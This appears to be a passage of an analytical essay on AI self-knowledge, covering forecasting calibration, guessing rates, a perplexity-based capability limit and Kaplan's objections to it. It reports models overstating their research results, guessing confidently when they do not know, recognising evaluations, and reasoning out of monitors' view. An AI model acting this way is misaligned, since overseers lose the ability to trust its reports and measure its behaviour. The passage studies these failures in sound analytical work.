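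- Another approach looked better, with a confidence of roughly 75 per cent. Developers could train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to consult people when it was in unfamiliar territory or had low confidence.

In the last idea, a system learns from examples to recognize when a problem is beyond its abilities, which is a reflective skill. Dewey thought this would be at most a few orders of magnitude harder than what AI could already learn.

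Soares replied that small early choices can cause lasting problems. In the 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security holes. Soares didn't expect most design flaws to end in catastrophe, though, because a seriously flawed system would most likely fail to work, or misbehave so obviously that its developers wouldn't release it. Christiano, whose ideas Dewey was drawing on, argued that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of trained systems, so MIRI would have to solve those problems too.

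Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, later found that supporters of the programme had made four arguments for it, two of which depend on very different theories. One needs a theory good enough to build at least one advanced AI that people understand. The other needs a theory that can roughly predict how any AI will behave, including a trained network that nobody can interpret. The first kind of theory helps only if developers use it to build their systems, which the leading developers don't do.

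Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI in terms close to Taylor's subsystem. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he writes that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, a simple process whose results are hard to interpret. So Soares was right that people could build very capable systems without a theory of good reasoning, and Dewey was right that those systems wouldn't fit MIRI's formalisms. But we can't infer from either fact how well the systems reason about themselves.

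### Where something else checks the answers

Some of the strongest results come from mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force, which answers one form of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Both proofs are in a form that a computer can check. About 10,000 AI agents found the fluid-flow proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026).

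A proof checker can replace much of a solver's ability to notice its own mistakes. Suppose an agent finds a correct proof in one attempt in 1,000 and is equally confident in every attempt. If 10,000 such agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99 per cent, and the checker picks out the correct proof. Without the checker, an attempt chosen at random would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A system that succeeds this way may also be a good judge of its own proofs, but its success doesn't require it.

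Forecasting is a better test of self-knowledge because a good score requires well-judged confidence as well as knowledge. A forecaster who gives a 95 per cent chance to events that happen 70 per cent of the time will score badly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasters. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

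Most forecasting questions have a known answer within months, and developers can practise on old ones. With that much feedback, a pile of hacks could also do well. The two pictures lead to different predictions for tasks where the feedback is weaker or rewards something else.

### Guessing and overstating

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Its test, AA-Omniscience, allows the model to decline to answer. The firm takes all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It published these results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026):

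| Model | Share of unknown answers on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The rate doesn't fall steadily as models become more capable. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index, yet it guessed almost three times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the index when the firm tested it and had the highest rate of the four.

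A high rate of wrong guesses on questions a model can't answer can be hard to notice if the model knows a great deal. Suppose model A knows the answers to 95 questions out of 100, guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest and declines the others. It gives about three wrong answers, so 97 per cent of its answers are right. Model B knows only 50, guesses wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest and declines the others. It gives two wrong answers, so 96 per cent of its answers are right. An ordinary user would find the two about equally reliable, but someone who asked only questions that A couldn't answer would get a confident error more than half the time. The Go attacker has the same advantage of choosing what the system faces.

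A model may guess because it can't tell that it doesn't know, or because its training rewarded guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess scores −0.8 on average. A system trained on the first kind of test would learn to guess even if it knew it was guessing. The guessing rate alone can't distinguish these causes, but asking the model how confident it is in each answer could. If its confidence is much lower for the wrong answers, it can tell when it doesn't know but guesses anyway.

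Research is harder to grade than factual questions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised. Two of the models had never seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

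The model's failure to match a new human discovery is unremarkable, since most human researchers would fail too. The model's overstatement of its results is more relevant here because it goes in a predictable direction. If overstatement is typical, even people who could not have done the experiments can improve on the model's estimate of its results by lowering it, so the model isn't efficient in Yudkowsky's sense relative to them.

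The same fault would slow a system that was improving itself. Suppose one in ten proposed changes helps, and the system recognises every good change but also wrongly accepts 30 per cent of the useless ones. Out of 100 changes it would adopt 10 good ones and 27 useless ones, so only about a quarter of its apparent improvements would be real. An independent test of each change would fix this, and Epoch AI in effect ran such a test from outside.

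### Language models and Newcomb's problem

Even an independent test can't settle every question in decision theory. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), by Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, separates questions whose answers every decision theorist would accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, from questions about what one should do, on which theorists disagree.

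Models that did better on questions of the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory more on the second. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but newer scores wouldn't explain the pattern. The more capable models may have understood the arguments better, or they may only have absorbed the opinions of the people who write most about such problems online. A causal decision theorist would say that the models had become better at decision theory but had reached the wrong conclusion.

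The test also measures a model's stated decisions, which can differ from those it makes when acting. A model might recommend refusing the two-box sale in an essay and then buy a box when acting as an agent with a budget. Finding out which rule it follows would require putting it in such situations many times without its recognising them as tests.

### Strange intelligence

These mixed results raise the question of whether it makes sense to place such systems on a single scale from narrow through human-level to superhuman. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it doesn't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them, any overall score depends on somebody's choice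 of weights.

The choice of weights can determine whether a machine ranks above people. Suppose people score 5 in each of science, persuasion and noticing their own errors, while a machine scores 9, 9 and 2. With equal weights, the machine averages 6.7 and looks well ahead of people. If noticing errors gets two thirds of the weight, the machine averages 4.3 and looks worse. The ranking reverses when noticing errors has about 57 per cent of the weight, and we can't work out from the scores what the weight should be.

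Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the human level is a shifting and partial standard. People stopped treating chess as the height of intellect once machines mastered it. People also do badly at tasks they seldom count as signs of intelligence, such as holding many items in memory or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. We can say that an AI is narrower than we are by almost any plausible measure, but that comparison covers only a small fraction of all possible tasks.

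On one account, intelligence is "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. It can be familiar in what it does and strange in how it does it. We should expect strange intelligence to fail in places where people wouldn't. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in a way that no person would notice and make an image classifier mislabel it. Some critics concluded that the classifier had never understood the objects. Later experiments found that classifiers respond consistently to features that are really in the image but that people can't see.

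Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't on its own show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. We don't conclude from optical illusions that people are stupid, though our errors might look absurd to a being that didn't make them. Success in one kind of task doesn't show broad ability either, so a very high IQ test score is little evidence of a machine's common sense.

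They think systems that combine superhuman strengths with deficits are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. This prediction is weaker than the argument about scales. A different architecture explains why a system's weaknesses will be in unexpected places, but not why they should persist when developers are working to fix them. The paper's examples include chatbots that can't count reliably, a weakness of models that are now several generations old.

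The argument about scales also doesn't affect comparisons in which one side is ahead in every skill. If a machine scores 9 in all three skills and people score 5, the machine is ahead with any weights. Arbital's definition of superintelligence needs only this sort of comparison, although someone still has to choose the skills. The weights matter for definitions that say "virtually all", and for systems like today's.

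### A yardstick made of text prediction

In November 2026 the problem of the single scale became practical. Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Such limits need a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

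A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, its loss is (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which the models haven't seen in training. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures translate into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean) for the right token:

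| Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that particular benchmarks go out of date within a few years, while this measure has kept tracking general progress since the first GPT models. Nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so the measure indicates that new abilities are coming but not which ones. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* similarly reports that performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, scales much more predictably than specific abilities do.

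*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of OpenAI's figures, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI helping with the work.

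### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Pachocki had conceded this weakness. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

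| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with nearly identical losses, scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

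Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with a margin from 35 to 75 per cent. If this held for the leading closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether it would hold, especially if companies put all their effort into the remaining methods.

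Kaplan's second objection is that a company could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss is worse but the model is just as capable. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intend. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

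Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A METR staff member quoted there thought it a much better guide than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan's figures support this, as they show that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

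### What the number hides

Loss is also an average, so a system with a blind spot can have the same loss as a very different system, a problem neither side dwelt on. The model above gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A model that gave them 0.4 every time would also have a loss of 0.92, although the first model is far better on half the text and far worse on the other half.

A blind spot on a rare kind of question hardly affects a model's average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to such a question, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 when a model without the blind spot would give it 0.5. This adds about 0.0006 to the average loss, which a day and a half of further improvement at OpenAI's recent rate would offset. But an opponent who knew about the question could ask it every time.

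Prediction loss may also reward some blind spots, because a model lowers it by predicting what people write. If most people misjudge a question, the model does best by predicting their misjudgement. Later training may correct this, but the loss won't show whether it did.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track how much of model development is done by AI and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI.

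The first of Kaplan's measures is still a single number and has some of the same limits. As with an IQ score, its intervals depend on how its makers modelled the tests, so a rise from 127 to 137 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 137 to 147. A model could also gain ten points from mathematics and coding without getting better at recognising its own mistakes. Testing directly for the ability to evade monitors avoids this problem, but it measures only one dangerous skill and would miss an honest system that was wrong about itself.

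### Whether the gaps close

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 looks more like the second picture, in which gaps close separately. AI systems' forecasting deficit almost vanished in about a year. Models also got better at rating philosophical arguments as their general ability grew, but they didn't guess less. Two of the strongest research systems of mid-2026 overstated their own results. If a core of good reasoning improved all these skills together, the pattern should have been more even.

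That inference isn't conclusive, because a system can have a skill it doesn't use. Models that can attach sensible probabilities to world events presumably have some sense of when they are unsure. If the same models give confident wrong answers to factual questions, the cause may be what their developers rewarded rather than a missing ability. In that case the models may have the core and lack only the motivation to use it, like Dung's superintelligence that gives excellent moral advice and ignores it.

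Comparisons between models of different sizes are similarly ambiguous. The Chinese site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. They fall from 3.19 for its small model Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models seem to behave better, but Kaplan warns that they have also become better at recognising evaluations. If a system behaves well because it notices it is being tested, its gain in that reflective skill makes its other reflective skills harder to measure.

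Kaplan also acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where monitors can read it. The remaining gaps may therefore become harder for people to see, even if there are fewer of them. Kaplan proposes strengthening the monitoring models along with the models they watch, which should help them catch specific acts such as tampering with an evaluation.

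None of these systems is superintelligent by Genewein and colleagues' working definition, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts. They are also inefficient relative to people in at least some domains, because people who have read the test results can predict that a given model will guess or will overrate its experiments. But that knowledge is public, so developers can use it as easily as opponents can.

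Developers have much better tools for repair than KataGo's developers had. They can penalise wrong answers more than silence, require independent checks of research results, or run the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Given enough time, the model can also repeat the question and compare its answers itself. Gemini 4 Argon's guessing rate of 4 per cent shows that a low rate is achievable. Carbon, released weeks later, had a higher rate, which suggests that a repair doesn't automatically carry over to the next model, although different effort settings may explain part of the change.
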